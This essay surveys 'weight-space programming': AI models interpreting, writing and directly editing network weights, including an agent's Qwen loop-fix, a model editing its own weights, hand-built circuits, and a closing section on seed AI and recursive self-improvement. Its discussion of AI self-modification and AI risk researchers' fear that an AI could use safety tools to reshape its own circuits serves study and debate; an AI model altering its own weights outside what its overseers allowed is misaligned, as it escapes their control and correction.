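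The four game networks play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a small grid. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the labels on their inputs, such as "agent" and "moving objects", make the networks much easier to read. According to Goedecke's code, 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect one labelled grid cell to one neuron. If the large weights for "agent" lie along the bottom row, the agent is probably a paddle and the game is probably Breakout. A few lines of Python turn these weights into heatmaps, and Goedecke thinks a person could name at least three of the games from them.

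A model that fits on a laptop can also interpret weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) used the study's prompts, and the model identified Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man after 46 to 65 minutes on each. The image generators were also easy to interpret because their last layer connects neurons directly to pixels, so its weights already look somewhat like the shape. Even so, Astra drew outlines where the networks produce filled shapes.

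In a harder test, Takehi and colleagues removed the input and output layers of three small language models, and Astra had to tell from the middle layers whether each had learned Python code, English or Japanese in Roman letters. It was right every time, but gave its answers only 48% to 62% confidence. It also identified the attention heads that copy earlier text, and its list matched the measured heads exactly in all three models. This is the strongest result on reading weights because it was checked independently. Astra found the heads with a method that Elhage and colleagues had already published.

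Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two copies of the full-sized Gemma model was sycophantic, meaning trained to flatter or agree with the user. It succeeded only after Takehi and colleagues let it see the model's attention patterns on up to 16 texts. That success could have been chance, since guessing would get three pairs right one time in eight.

### Networks written from scratch

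Astra wrote networks for three games from MinAtar, a collection of miniature Atari games, without seeing any of them played. Over 1,000 episodes, its Breakout network averaged 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for the PPO network. The PPO networks scored clearly higher at Seaquest, by 88.9 to 53.1, and slightly higher at Asterix, by 55.2 to 53.2.

As Maier explains, Astra first designed a program, such as one that predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and then translated it into weights. Writing weights this way doesn't require understanding weights that training produced. Goedecke points out that people have already written small networks by hand with the same method. The study doesn't compare Astra's networks with the same programs written as ordinary code, which should play about equally well.

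Astra built a stronger Go network when it could run the network and get feedback. It wrote rules about liberties, threatened groups and eyes into 1.5 million weights. Without test runs, Astra's network won 54% to 55% of 2,000 games against each of two small networks trained with PPO, but only 26% to 43% against a PPO network of its own size. When Astra had 50 requests to run the network, the win rates rose to 81–84% against the small networks and 70–79% against the same-size one. None of the players searched ahead, and Takehi and colleagues didn't test the network against an established Go program.

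The driving experiment comes closest to repairing trained weights by reading alone. A car has to back up before it can jump a ramp. After about a billion steps of PPO training, according to APPSO's *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), the network still drove straight at the slope and got stuck. Astra received the weights, a description of the scene and of the network's inputs and outputs, and a recording of one failure. In one reply it changed 3.5% of the weights, about 6,000 numbers, and the car then succeeded in all of more than a thousand test episodes. This leaves little doubt that the edit works, but the experiment covers only one edit to one network.

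### What the Qwen edit changed

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open language model from Alibaba. In thinking mode, it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Alibaba warns that it can get stuck in loops. Takehi and colleagues tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. It hit that limit 93% of the time.

Astra's instructions were to improve the model's maths without training it. According to *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem but gave no method for fixing it. Astra confirmed the looping in the model's answers. It then wrote four pairs of short texts, with and without repetition, and used the difference between the model's hidden states on the two versions to find a direction $u$ associated with looping. It traced this direction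 to the MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19, and subtracted it from part of each block's second matrix.

In such a matrix, each column holds what one neuron writes into the residual stream. If $a$ lists the activity of the neurons, and $c$ lists how much of $u$ the edit removes from each column, then

$$W' = W - u\,c^\top, \qquad W'a = Wa - (c^\top a)\,u.$$

The edited block therefore outputs the same thing as before, minus some amount of $u$. The amount depends on which neurons are active, so it varies by token. Wang and colleagues identify this as a form of activation steering, a known technique in which researchers push a running model's activations along a chosen direction, though Astra's edit builds the push into the weights.

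The edit covered 131,072 weights. The hidden state has 1,024 entries, so this is the size of 128 complete columns, out of 7,168 in the two matrices. An audit by Carlos Toledo, described in Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026), found that 130,188 stored values had changed. Rounding probably explains why the other 884 did not, since a small enough change can disappear when the hardware stores the number at low precision.

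After the edit, 33.1% of answers hit the token limit. The score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, it rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. The maths gain is about as large as one would expect from finishing more answers. The share of answers that finished rose by 60 percentage points and accuracy rose by 40, and the newly finished problems probably included harder ones.

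Finding the edit took much more work than its size suggests. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, counts 158 conversational turns and 80 Python runs over 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to a service outage. Each of the 50 requests to run the model could contain hundreds of examples. Takehi and colleagues also tried lower limits on requests, with one search for each. With 25 requests, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was 39.9%, lower than the 49.0% from a search with 10. These uneven results suggest that luck plays a large part in a single search.

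### Simpler ways to stop the loops

A user could have avoided most of the problem by leaving thinking mode off, which is the model's default. In an independent test with thinking off and the same token limit, the unedited model scored 44% to 52% on MATH-500, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). Toledo got 44% with thinking off and the other settings that the makers recommend. The edit did repair thinking mode under identical settings, but the repaired model was about as accurate as the original with thinking off.

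Fine-tuning is also much faster. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) provides the comparison with gradient descent that the MIT study lacked. Syed trained between 140 and 139,750 of the model's weights, chosen for having the largest gradients, on the model's own correct answers. This took two to nine minutes on one GPU. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, and 50 training examples were enough. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised accuracy to only 16.3%.

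The largest gradients fell mostly on one channel in each of the first three layers, and that channel's value hardly changes from token to token. Because these weights multiply a nearly constant input, changing them in effect adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Syed confirmed this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, which made it as accurate as a model edited only in those channels.

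Which edit is better depends on the token limit. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's reproduction and the gradient edits scored about 45.6%. The gradient edits did better at every limit up to 16,384 tokens, and at 4,096 they scored 39.5% to Astra's 6.7%. A combination of Astra's edit and a half-strength gradient edit scored 62.2% at the longest limit and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone, so Astra's edit had left much of the fault in place.

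Wang and colleagues also improved Astra's edit by keeping its direction $u$ and training the vector that determines how hard to push. They found that Astra's short invented texts gave a better direction than the model's real answers would have, so Astra's choice to use them contributed to the result.

Several critics argue that a skilled person could have done all this. Like Astra, Goedecke would have started by comparing looping and non-looping texts, and thinks that language models will help AI research mainly by improving training. On this view, editing weights directly is like patching a compiled program, when changing the source code and recompiling is usually better. The claim that a skilled person could have done the same is a good answer to the study's suggestion that Astra went well beyond human ability. It matters less for the limits of editing, which depend on whether a suitable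 edit exists and whether any editor can find it.

Takehi and colleagues had already conceded the most important point in their post, which is that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. They ran the Gemma test themselves to check this, and Astra barely improved Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops. They also released every prompt, reply and program from the reported experiments, which allowed an engineer at Hugging Face to rebuild the edited model and rerun its evaluation. They still predict that language models will soon optimize networks' weights directly.

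### Sixteen searches in Shanghai

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether the approach works beyond one search and one benchmark. They had Astra edit two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, for seven benchmarks each, and repeated the smaller model's maths search twice. Each search started from the original weights and allowed 50 requests to run the model and up to 300 Python analyses. Astra could test its edits on development questions but never saw the final test.

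Their instructions listed repetition as only one possible cause of failure and ruled out crude fixes, such as making the model skip its thinking or rescaling a whole matrix. At the end of a search, Astra could submit an edit or keep the original weights. The table gives percent accuracy on the final test before and after each edit, including six that Astra discarded.

| Benchmark | Subject | 0.8B model | 9B model |
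|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 8.35 → 37.80 | 97.70 → 97.35 (discarded) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 25.25 → 29.67 | 80.05 → 81.06 (discarded) |
| MedXpertQA | Medicine | 10.57 → 10.81 (discarded) | 34.57 → 33.46 (discarded) |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 34.17 → 35.07 (discarded) | 82.89 → 82.15 (discarded) |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 21.40 → 58.12 | 89.30 → 91.14 |
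| SciBench | University-level science problems | 1.38 → 18.49 | 72.46 → 75.49 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.54 → 3.08 |

Only the small model made large gains, all on tests where it started with very low scores. The 9B model's gain on SciCode was equivalent to solving one more of the 65 programming tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the 9B model having less room to improve, but it still got almost two-thirds of MedXpertQA wrong, and Astra found no edit worth keeping on that test. Besides room to improve, the editor therefore needs a fault that it can locate and correct.

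Results on the development questions were often misleading. The best edit for the 9B model's maths appeared to raise accuracy from 54.69% to 84.38%, but slightly lowered it on the final test. Such reversals are expected when an editor tries many changes on small samples and picks the one with the best score. Astra's follow-up checks caught most such cases. One edit to the small model for MedXpertQA cut unfinished answers from 502 to 296 in a sample of 3,072, but correct answers also fell, from 1,376 to 1,356. On the final test, the six discarded edits changed accuracy by almost exactly zero on average, so Astra lost little by discarding them.

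### One column, 1,023 numbers

The most successful maths edit changed a single column of one matrix, the column that holds what neuron 507 writes in the MLP block of layer 23. Astra took the vectors that the model uses to score possible next words. It averaged those for five words of doubt ("Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe", "Perhaps"), and subtracted the average for eight words of progress, such as "Therefore", "Next" and "Let". After adjusting for the model's final scaling and setting the length to one, it had a direction $u$. The edit was

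$$W' = W - u\,e_{507}^\top, \qquad W'a = Wa - a_{507}\,u,$$

where $e_{507}$ is a vector with a one in position 507 and zeros elsewhere. When neuron 507 has a positive activation, the edit makes the doubt words less likely relative to the progress words. The column has 1,024 entries, and 1,023 of them changed.

Astra ran several controls on 48 development questions, limiting answers to 8,192 tokens. The original model got 6 right and the edited model got 20. Switching off neuron 507 gave 4 correct answers, and pushing in the opposite direction gave none. A random direction of the same length gave 10, which is some evidence that the choice of direction mattered, though Astra tried only one random direction. At the full token limit, a weaker or stronger $u$ than the one above gave fewer correct answers.

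On 1,152 fresh development questions, the edit raised the number of correct answers from 126 to 484. It corrected 377 wrong answers and made 19 right answers wrong. Those 19 are 15% of the original model's correct answers, although random variation between runs probably accounts for some of them. Neither version solved any of a separate set of 64 harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

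The repeat searches found quite different edits to the same matrix.

| Search | Values changed | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First search | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| First repeat | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Second repeat | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

The least successful edit changed about a thousand times as many values as the best one, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to an edit's effect. The searches weren't exact repeats, because in the first repeat Astra's instructions focused on looping until 46 of the 50 requests had been used. Even so, the results varied too much between searches for a single one to be enough to judge the method, and most published results, including MIT's, come from single searches.

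### What transferred to other tasks

An edit made for one task often helped with another. Without further changes, the small model's maths edit raised its IFEval score by 12.18 points and its SciBench score by 20.10 points. This brought SciBench to 21.48%, compared with 18.49% for the edit Astra had designed for that benchmark. The IFEval edit raised the MATH-500 score from 8.35% to 21.40%, but added less than two points on SciBench. The effect was smaller in the 9B model, where the IFEval and SciBench edits each did slightly better on the other's benchmark than the edit designed for it.

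The simplest explanation is that these edits all help the model finish its answers. For example, the 9B model's IFEval edit multiplied one column by −32. Across 1,920 development answers, it reduced the number that hit the token limit from 58 to 2, and accuracy rose by 1.7 points. An edit for maths also beat a dedicated edit for science problems, which should not have happened if the edits had taught the model separate skills. However, the maths edit didn't help the small model with SciCode, and some edits lowered scores on other tasks.

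The edits also changed the same parts of the network in different ways. For GPQA Diamond, Astra switched off one attention head in the 9B model, but for SciCode it multiplied that head's output by 2.5. Combining both edits would require making the head's effect depend on the type of question.

### A model that edits its own weights

In a later experiment, Qwen3.5-27B edited its own weights (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). It had access to the weights and its graded answers to practice problems, and it could make 20 requests to run itself. The software blocked gradients and optimizers. Before each final decision, the software tested the edit once on practice problems that the model couldn't otherwise use.

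The model withdrew its edit in five of eight such sessions and submitted it in three. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. In every linear-attention layer, it added 0.5 to a setting that controls how quickly the layer's running memory fades. The edited model again ran out of tokens less often. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

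Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2B model made no edit, the 4B model withdrew edits that had reduced its score to zero, and the 9B model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 4B and 9B models had added random noise to their weights, while the 27B model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, though they ran only a few sessions at each size.

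They also damaged a copy of the 27B model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise. The copy solved none of the test problems. The intact model, told only that some values were corrupt, measured the matrices and found one whose largest weight was 1,397 times its median. It then capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which restored accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, so changing the 19 undamaged matrices lowered it by 22 points. The repair also worked on image questions that the model had not used to find it. However, the fault was easy to locate, since noise this strong stands out in a list of maximum values.

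The choice of editor matters for other models too. Downes (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* that when Lex Toumbourou worked through weight-space programming examples with two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5.

### Which earlier limits these editors removed

ROME and its successors need someone to supply a prompt and the new answer, and they usually edit layers chosen in advance. Astra was given only a goal, such as better maths, and worked out which fault to correct, where to intervene and how strongly. The need for such detailed instructions was therefore a limit of the earlier tools. So was their restriction to replacing stored associations, because the Qwen edits changed a general habit and carried over to new problems and other subjects. The next section considers whether such an edit can ever add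 an ability that the network lacked.

The mathematics of interference also limited these editors. The column-507 edit is a rank-one change to one matrix, like a ROME edit, and it shifts the output for every input that activates neuron 507. Astra could choose a neuron and a direction for which the shift did more good than harm, but it could not make the change apply only to useless doubts. When it tested the edited model, it found that the edit was imperfectly selective, and two attempts to add a correcting edit lowered the score.

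No one tested whether a language model can avoid the gradual damage caused by thousands of edits. Every search in Shanghai started from the original weights and ended with at most one package of changes. The closest example of a long series of edits is in Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*. A language model wrote a program that filled 97% of a new model's storage with tables of text statistics, and gradient descent trained the remaining network of 103 million weights. After 10,000 successive edits, the new model answered 99.9% of the edited questions correctly and gave the same answers as before to 98.2% of unrelated ones. But those edits went into a separate layer outside the trained network, so they avoided interference the same way retrieval does.

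## Can an edit add an ability the network lacked?

The column-507 edit raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on MATH-500 from 8% to 38%, but neither the original nor the edited model solved any of 64 harder problems. This suggests that the edit released an ability the model already had rather than adding a new one. People and AI agents have now added abilities with other edits, mostly by writing a known algorithm into new weights, either in a small network of their own or inside an enlarged language model.

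### Releasing and adding

An edit releases an ability if the unedited network could already do the task with a suitable prompt or enough attempts. It adds an ability if no prompt and no reasonable number of attempts would have been enough. The definition holds the weights fixed because, by the reachability argument, a network whose weights may change can acquire any ability its architecture allows.

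Repeated sampling is a cheap test. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 256 attempts include at least one success 92% of the time. Hu and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of the 64 harder problems. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem would solve none of them about half the time, so their result doesn't rule out a weak ability in either model.

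Repeated sampling can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Tasks with long exact answers avoid this problem because a random guess at a 40-digit product, for example, is almost never right.

Another test is to improve the prompt by asking for step-by-step reasoning, showing worked examples or including the whole algorithm. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B add long numbers step by step. It got 15% of sums right at 15 digits and none of 20 at 20 digits. But 19 of those 20 answers reached the 1,536-token limit before giving a result, so a higher limit might have raised the score.

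Another of the tasks, tracking which person holds which object after a series of swaps, gives clearer evidence. The model stayed within five points of chance both when it reasoned step by step and when the prompt contained the algorithm. These results are strong signs that the model lacked the ability, although testing a finite number of prompts can't prove that no prompt would work.

### A circuit built by hand

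*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in a language called RASP. The compiler converts operations on single tokens into MLP blocks, and operations that move information between tokens into attention.

One program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Of the 14 entries in the compiled network's hidden state, twelve describe the input, one holds a variable called `is_x`, and one holds the fraction. For the input "x a c x", preceded by a start-of-text marker, the network works as follows.

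1. An MLP block writes 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x" and leaves 0 elsewhere, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head gives a score of 100 to every token up to the current one, 50 to the start marker and 0 to later tokens. Attention exponentiates these scores and scales them to add up to one. At the third position, the first three tokens each get a weight of 1/3, and the marker's weight is smaller by a factor of $e^{50}$.
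3. The head averages `is_x` with these weights and writes the result into the answer entry. The four answers are $1$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$, $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and $\tfrac{2}{4}$.

The circuit is easy to write because each variable has an entry that no other component uses. Lindner and colleagues later used gradient descent to compress the 14 entries into six without reducing accuracy. Performance fell with fewer than six.

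People have also written harder circuits by hand. Papailiopoulos maintains a leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. The smallest entry with hand-written weights has 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry has 62, and both score 100% on the test. The rules count a shared parameter once and exclude fixed position encodings. A hand-written entry proves that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not gradient descent would find the weights.

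*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains the design of an entry with 36 parameters. Its attention weights fall by a factor of ten from one digit to the next, which supplies the powers of ten, and the network holds the whole sum in a single number. For each digit of the answer, it adds one half to every candidate digit and picks the candidate whose result is closest to what remains of the sum. If 7.3 remains, it picks 7, because 7.5 is off by 0.2, while 6.5 is off by 0.8 and 8.5 by 1.2.

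The designer doubts that training could find this solution, partly because its very large output scores would make training unstable. The solution also needs 64-bit numbers, since 32-bit numbers hold only about seven significant digits.

In principle, this approach extends to any algorithm. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues) shows how to set a transformer's weights so that it emulates a small general-purpose computer when run in a loop. In practice, someone first has to know the algorithm. The designer of the 36-parameter adder says they can "hand code" the algorithm for addition "but not the one for writing poetry."

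The game-playing networks that Astra wrote belong in this category. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), each language model's ordinary programs outscored the networks that model wrote.

### Free space and full models

A trained model has no entries set aside for a new circuit. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, gives a lower bound on the cost of making room. Let $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_d$ be the average squared strengths of the hidden state along its $d$ main directions. Clearing any $K$ directions for a new circuit deletes whatever they carried, so the average squared error is at least

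$$\sum_{i=d-K+1}^{d} \sigma_i,$$

the sum of the $K$ smallest strengths. In a trained model this is greater than zero, because the model uses every direction at least slightly.

The loss can still be small. If the directions have strengths of 100, 10 and 1, clearing the weakest one removes less than 1% of the total. The bound also doesn't determine whether any answer changes, and it assumes that nobody trains the model afterwards to recover the loss.

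Sah avoided this problem by widening the hidden state. For an arithmetic circuit in Qwen3.5-4B, Sah added $K = 2{,}555$ entries to the existing $d = 2{,}560$. Each layer divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, so adding zeros would make the old entries about 1.41 times too large after the division. Multiplying the old entries by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)} \approx 0.71$ corrects this.

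The same division also rescales the new circuit's numbers by an unknown amount that can vary more than 250-fold. Sah's circuits therefore carry a reference value alongside each number and use the ratio of the two, which rescaling doesn't change. On six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication, the widened Qwen model scored 100% and a widened Granite model from IBM scored 99.2%. LoRA adapters trained on 12,800 examples scored 61.7% and 42.2%.

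Rivadeneira Quintero had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, write new attention heads and MLP neurons into the existing layers of two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. Each addition has a gate that outputs exactly zero unless the prompt looks like the intended task. One multiplication circuit uses 100 new heads and 6,252 new neurons. The agent could run the models only on practice problems with factors of up to six digits, but its circuits scored 100% on factors of 13 to 20 digits. LoRA adapters trained on the same practice problems scored about 0.5% on those longer factors.

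The object-tracking task is the best evidence that an edit can add an ability. The unedited Qwen model was close to chance even with help. After the edit, the median score on new problems was 100% in Qwen and 98.6% in Gemma. Another task asks whether a person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. The unedited Qwen model scored 52% on it when answering directly but 83.6% when reasoning step by step, so the circuit, which scored 100%, made an existing ability quicker and more reliable.

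The agent's manual contained designs from earlier sessions for object tracking, multiplication and the liar puzzles, but for two other tasks it described only what to compute. One of these was to determine whether a list of walking directions leads back to the start. The agent designed a circuit that reads each instruction as a move or a turn, tracks the heading and checks whether the moves add up to zero. All the finished circuits for these two tasks scored 100%, but three of the ten Qwen sessions ran out of time without producing one.

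These circuits are also narrow, and some lost accuracy when the questions used different wording. The ten addition circuits each got all 3,000 test sums right, up to 30 digits, but all ten can fail when a carry has to pass through a long run of columns whose digits add up to 9. The critical length is between five and eight columns. The sum 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445 has nine such columns in a row. A random column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so a set of 3,000 random test sums contains only about 0.35 runs of five on average, and the perfect scores are weak evidence about such cases.

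Both projects made the network larger, so they don't show that the same circuits would fit into the models' existing weights. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) keeps the model's size but uses training to fit the program in. It compiles a program with Tracr, then fine-tunes a language model until a projection of the model's hidden states matches the compiled network's hidden states. The training also penalizes changes to the model's other behaviour.

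### Thirteen trained numbers

Zeng and Lee proved that low-rank changes can turn one network into another. This holds even if the starting network's weights are random, in which case all of the ability must come from the edit. The low-rank changes then contain about twice as many numbers as the target network. The proof computes the changes from the target's weights, and Zeng and Lee do not address how an optimizer might find them. Their transformer version omits the residual stream.

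They also proved that where an edit goes can matter more than its size. If the first layer of a random network stays frozen, no change to the later layers can make the network match a given one-layer target. A frozen ReLU layer sets some of its values to zero, and later layers can't recover the information lost.

Trained updates can be far smaller than the theorem suggests. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes each matrix by

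$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the matrix's two strongest input and output directions, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Only the numbers $v_i$ are trainable, and many matrices can share them. With 13 of these numbers (26 bytes in total), Qwen2.5-7B scored 91% on GSM8K's school-level problems.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model, 76% and 88.2%. The gain is clearer on six harder mathematics tests, where a 13-parameter update raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. That is about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

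Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed to change only its style, for example by writing longer answers. The form of the update supports this, because the update can only remix directions that are already the strongest in each matrix, which leaves little room for a new circuit. The small number of parameters is weaker evidence, since a ten-parameter network can do long addition.

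Finding the 13 numbers took 90,000 graded answers on GSM8K, since the training run went through 7,500 problems three times and sampled four answers per problem each time. The result proves that a tiny, valuable edit exists, but not that an editor could find it without such feedback.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

TinyLoRA worked well only with reinforcement learning (RL), where the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. With ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, 13 parameters reached 83%. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives models new reasoning abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. The answer affects how much of a reasoning model's skill a small edit could reproduce.

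The case for the second view starts from the update rule. In its basic form, RL adjusts the weights $\theta$ along

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of a sampled answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives it, and $R$ is the reward. If every sampled answer is wrong and earns zero, the update is zero. RL can therefore learn only from problems that the model already solves some of the time.

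In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after RL by pass@k. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more with many attempts. In another 2025 study, Rajani and colleagues concluded that RL amplifies existing abilities. The TinyLoRA results from 2026 also suggest this.

There is also evidence for new abilities. In the 2025 study ProRL, researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. It then solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Also in 2025, Yuan and colleagues taught a model simple operations on strings and then used RL to train it to combine them. The model could then carry out longer combinations than it had practised.

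Some of the TinyLoRA results also fit this view. On a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialized for mathematics, training 196 parameters raised the score on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 20%, while training all the weights raised it to 40%. Some of what the model learned through RL therefore did not fit into a tiny update. Showing that this was a new ability would require comparing the trained model with many attempts by the original. Llama models gained less than Qwen models from tiny updates, possibly because Qwen's original training included similar problems.

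Much of the disagreement may come from long problems. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem is about one in a billion, so no practical number of samples would reveal any ability. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, that chance rises to 21%. The model has then gained an ability by the sampling test, even though RL only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

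### Carrying over an ability

Task vectors avoid the problem of finding an edit by taking it from an earlier training run. If fine-tuning changes the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_A$ for one task and to $\theta_B$ for another, an editor can try

$$\theta = \theta_0 + a(\theta_A - \theta_0) + b(\theta_B - \theta_0).$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both one half, this is the average of the two fine-tuned models, the simplest form of merging. The combined model works to the extent that each change has little effect on how the network handles the other task's inputs. The same condition lets one fact edit remain in place after another is made.

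Merging also requires that the models share an ancestor. Take a network with two neurons that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x.$$

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons computes $x$ if its incoming weights are $(1, -1)$ and its outgoing weights are $(1, -1)$. A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order has incoming weights $(-1, 1)$ and outgoing weights $(-1, 1)$, and it also computes $x$. Averaging the two networks sets every weight to zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input. Fine-tuned copies of one model usually keep their neurons in the same order, so their weight differences from the original model can be added.

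Task vectors occasionally improve a model on a task that nobody trained it for directly. Ilharco and colleagues found that when four tasks are related as in the analogy "A is to B as C is to D", combining the vectors from three of them can improve a model on the fourth. This requires no training data for the fourth task, but it does require a training run for each of the other three.

Compiling can transfer an ability between networks that were not derived from the same model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds the calculations of a small trained network into layers added to a larger language model. For the compiled version to be exact, the smaller network has to be trained within the larger model's numerical limits. The paper also lists projects that compiled a processor and a file system into Qwen3.5 models.

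A generator network can write weights for tasks outside its own training. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues trained one to produce small networks that add numbers modulo a prime. The networks it produced were nearly perfect for the primes it was trained on and partly successful for new ones.

### Repair, transfer or new ability

These cases are easier to tell apart by asking what the unedited model could do with help and where the ability came from. The number of changed weights doesn't distinguish them.

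| Edit | Untouched model with help | Source of the ability | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 507 in Qwen3.5-0.8B | Already solved some problems of the same kind | The model's own weights | Repair |
| Circuit for the liar puzzles | 83.6% with step-by-step reasoning | An algorithm from the manual | Faster route to an existing ability |
| Task vector | Depends on the task | An earlier training run | Transfer, or repair if the base model could already do the task |
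| Circuit for object tracking | Close to chance | An algorithm from the manual | New ability |

To repair an ability, an editor has to find the fault, and to transfer one, the editor needs a model already trained to have it. To write a new ability from scratch, the editor has to know an algorithm for it and find room in the network for the circuit. People know algorithms for arithmetic and for tracking swaps, but nobody knows a comparable algorithm for writing well or for choosing a promising line of proof. For now, a model gets such abilities from training or from another trained model.

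## Could an AI improve itself by editing its weights instead of retraining?

Training a frontier model takes months. An AI that could make itself more capable by editing its own weights would skip that wait, and the improved version could start on the next edit immediately. How far this could go depends on how many of the gains from training can also come from editing.

### Seed AI and compiled code

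Alan Turing suggested in 1947 that a machine might learn from experience by altering its own instructions. In essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, discussed a "seed AI", a program that understands its own source code well enough to rewrite it. If such a program found a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it could replace the one it uses and do all its later research with a better memory.

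Yudkowsky compared two laws of growth. If a fixed designer improves a system at a steady rate $m$, the system's ability after time $t$ is $y = mt$. If the system does its own designing, and a better system designs faster, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad y = e^{mt}.$$

Yudkowsky expected an AI's repeated self-improvement either to stall early or to keep accelerating, because any outcome in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

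Neural networks fit this picture badly. Their weights resemble compiled code, the machine instructions that a computer generates from a program people can read. The source code corresponds to the architecture, the data and the training procedure. To improve itself, an AI would change these and retrain, which is the equivalent of recompiling. But recompiling an ordinary program usually takes minutes, so programmers seldom need to patch the compiled version. When retraining takes months, editing the weights directly is much more attractive.

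Direct editing can sometimes match fine-tuning. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four frontier models turn a few examples of a task into a weight change. In most runs, the edits were as accurate as fine-tuning on the same examples. They did worse when the wording changed, and one model's edits fell below fine-tuning once unfinished runs counted as failures. Goedecke, who compared editing to patching a compiled program, leans toward the view that editing will always lose to training. One reason to expect this is that training gets more information from running the network. Testing an edit gives a score, while a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass and shows how a small change to any of the weights would affect the error.

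Others think that good enough interpretability tools would let an AI tune its own circuits. Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon optimize weights by reasoning about them, and Fan and colleagues call the separation between training and use a limit of current tools. Some AI risk researchers also expect this and fear it, because an AI could use tools built for safety research to inspect and adjust millions of its own small circuits.

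The leading companies are instead trying to have AI systems do the research and training that people do now. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reports that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios calls this recursive self-improvement too, although the AI may understand its own weights no better than its developers do.

### Does retraining hold back a software explosion?

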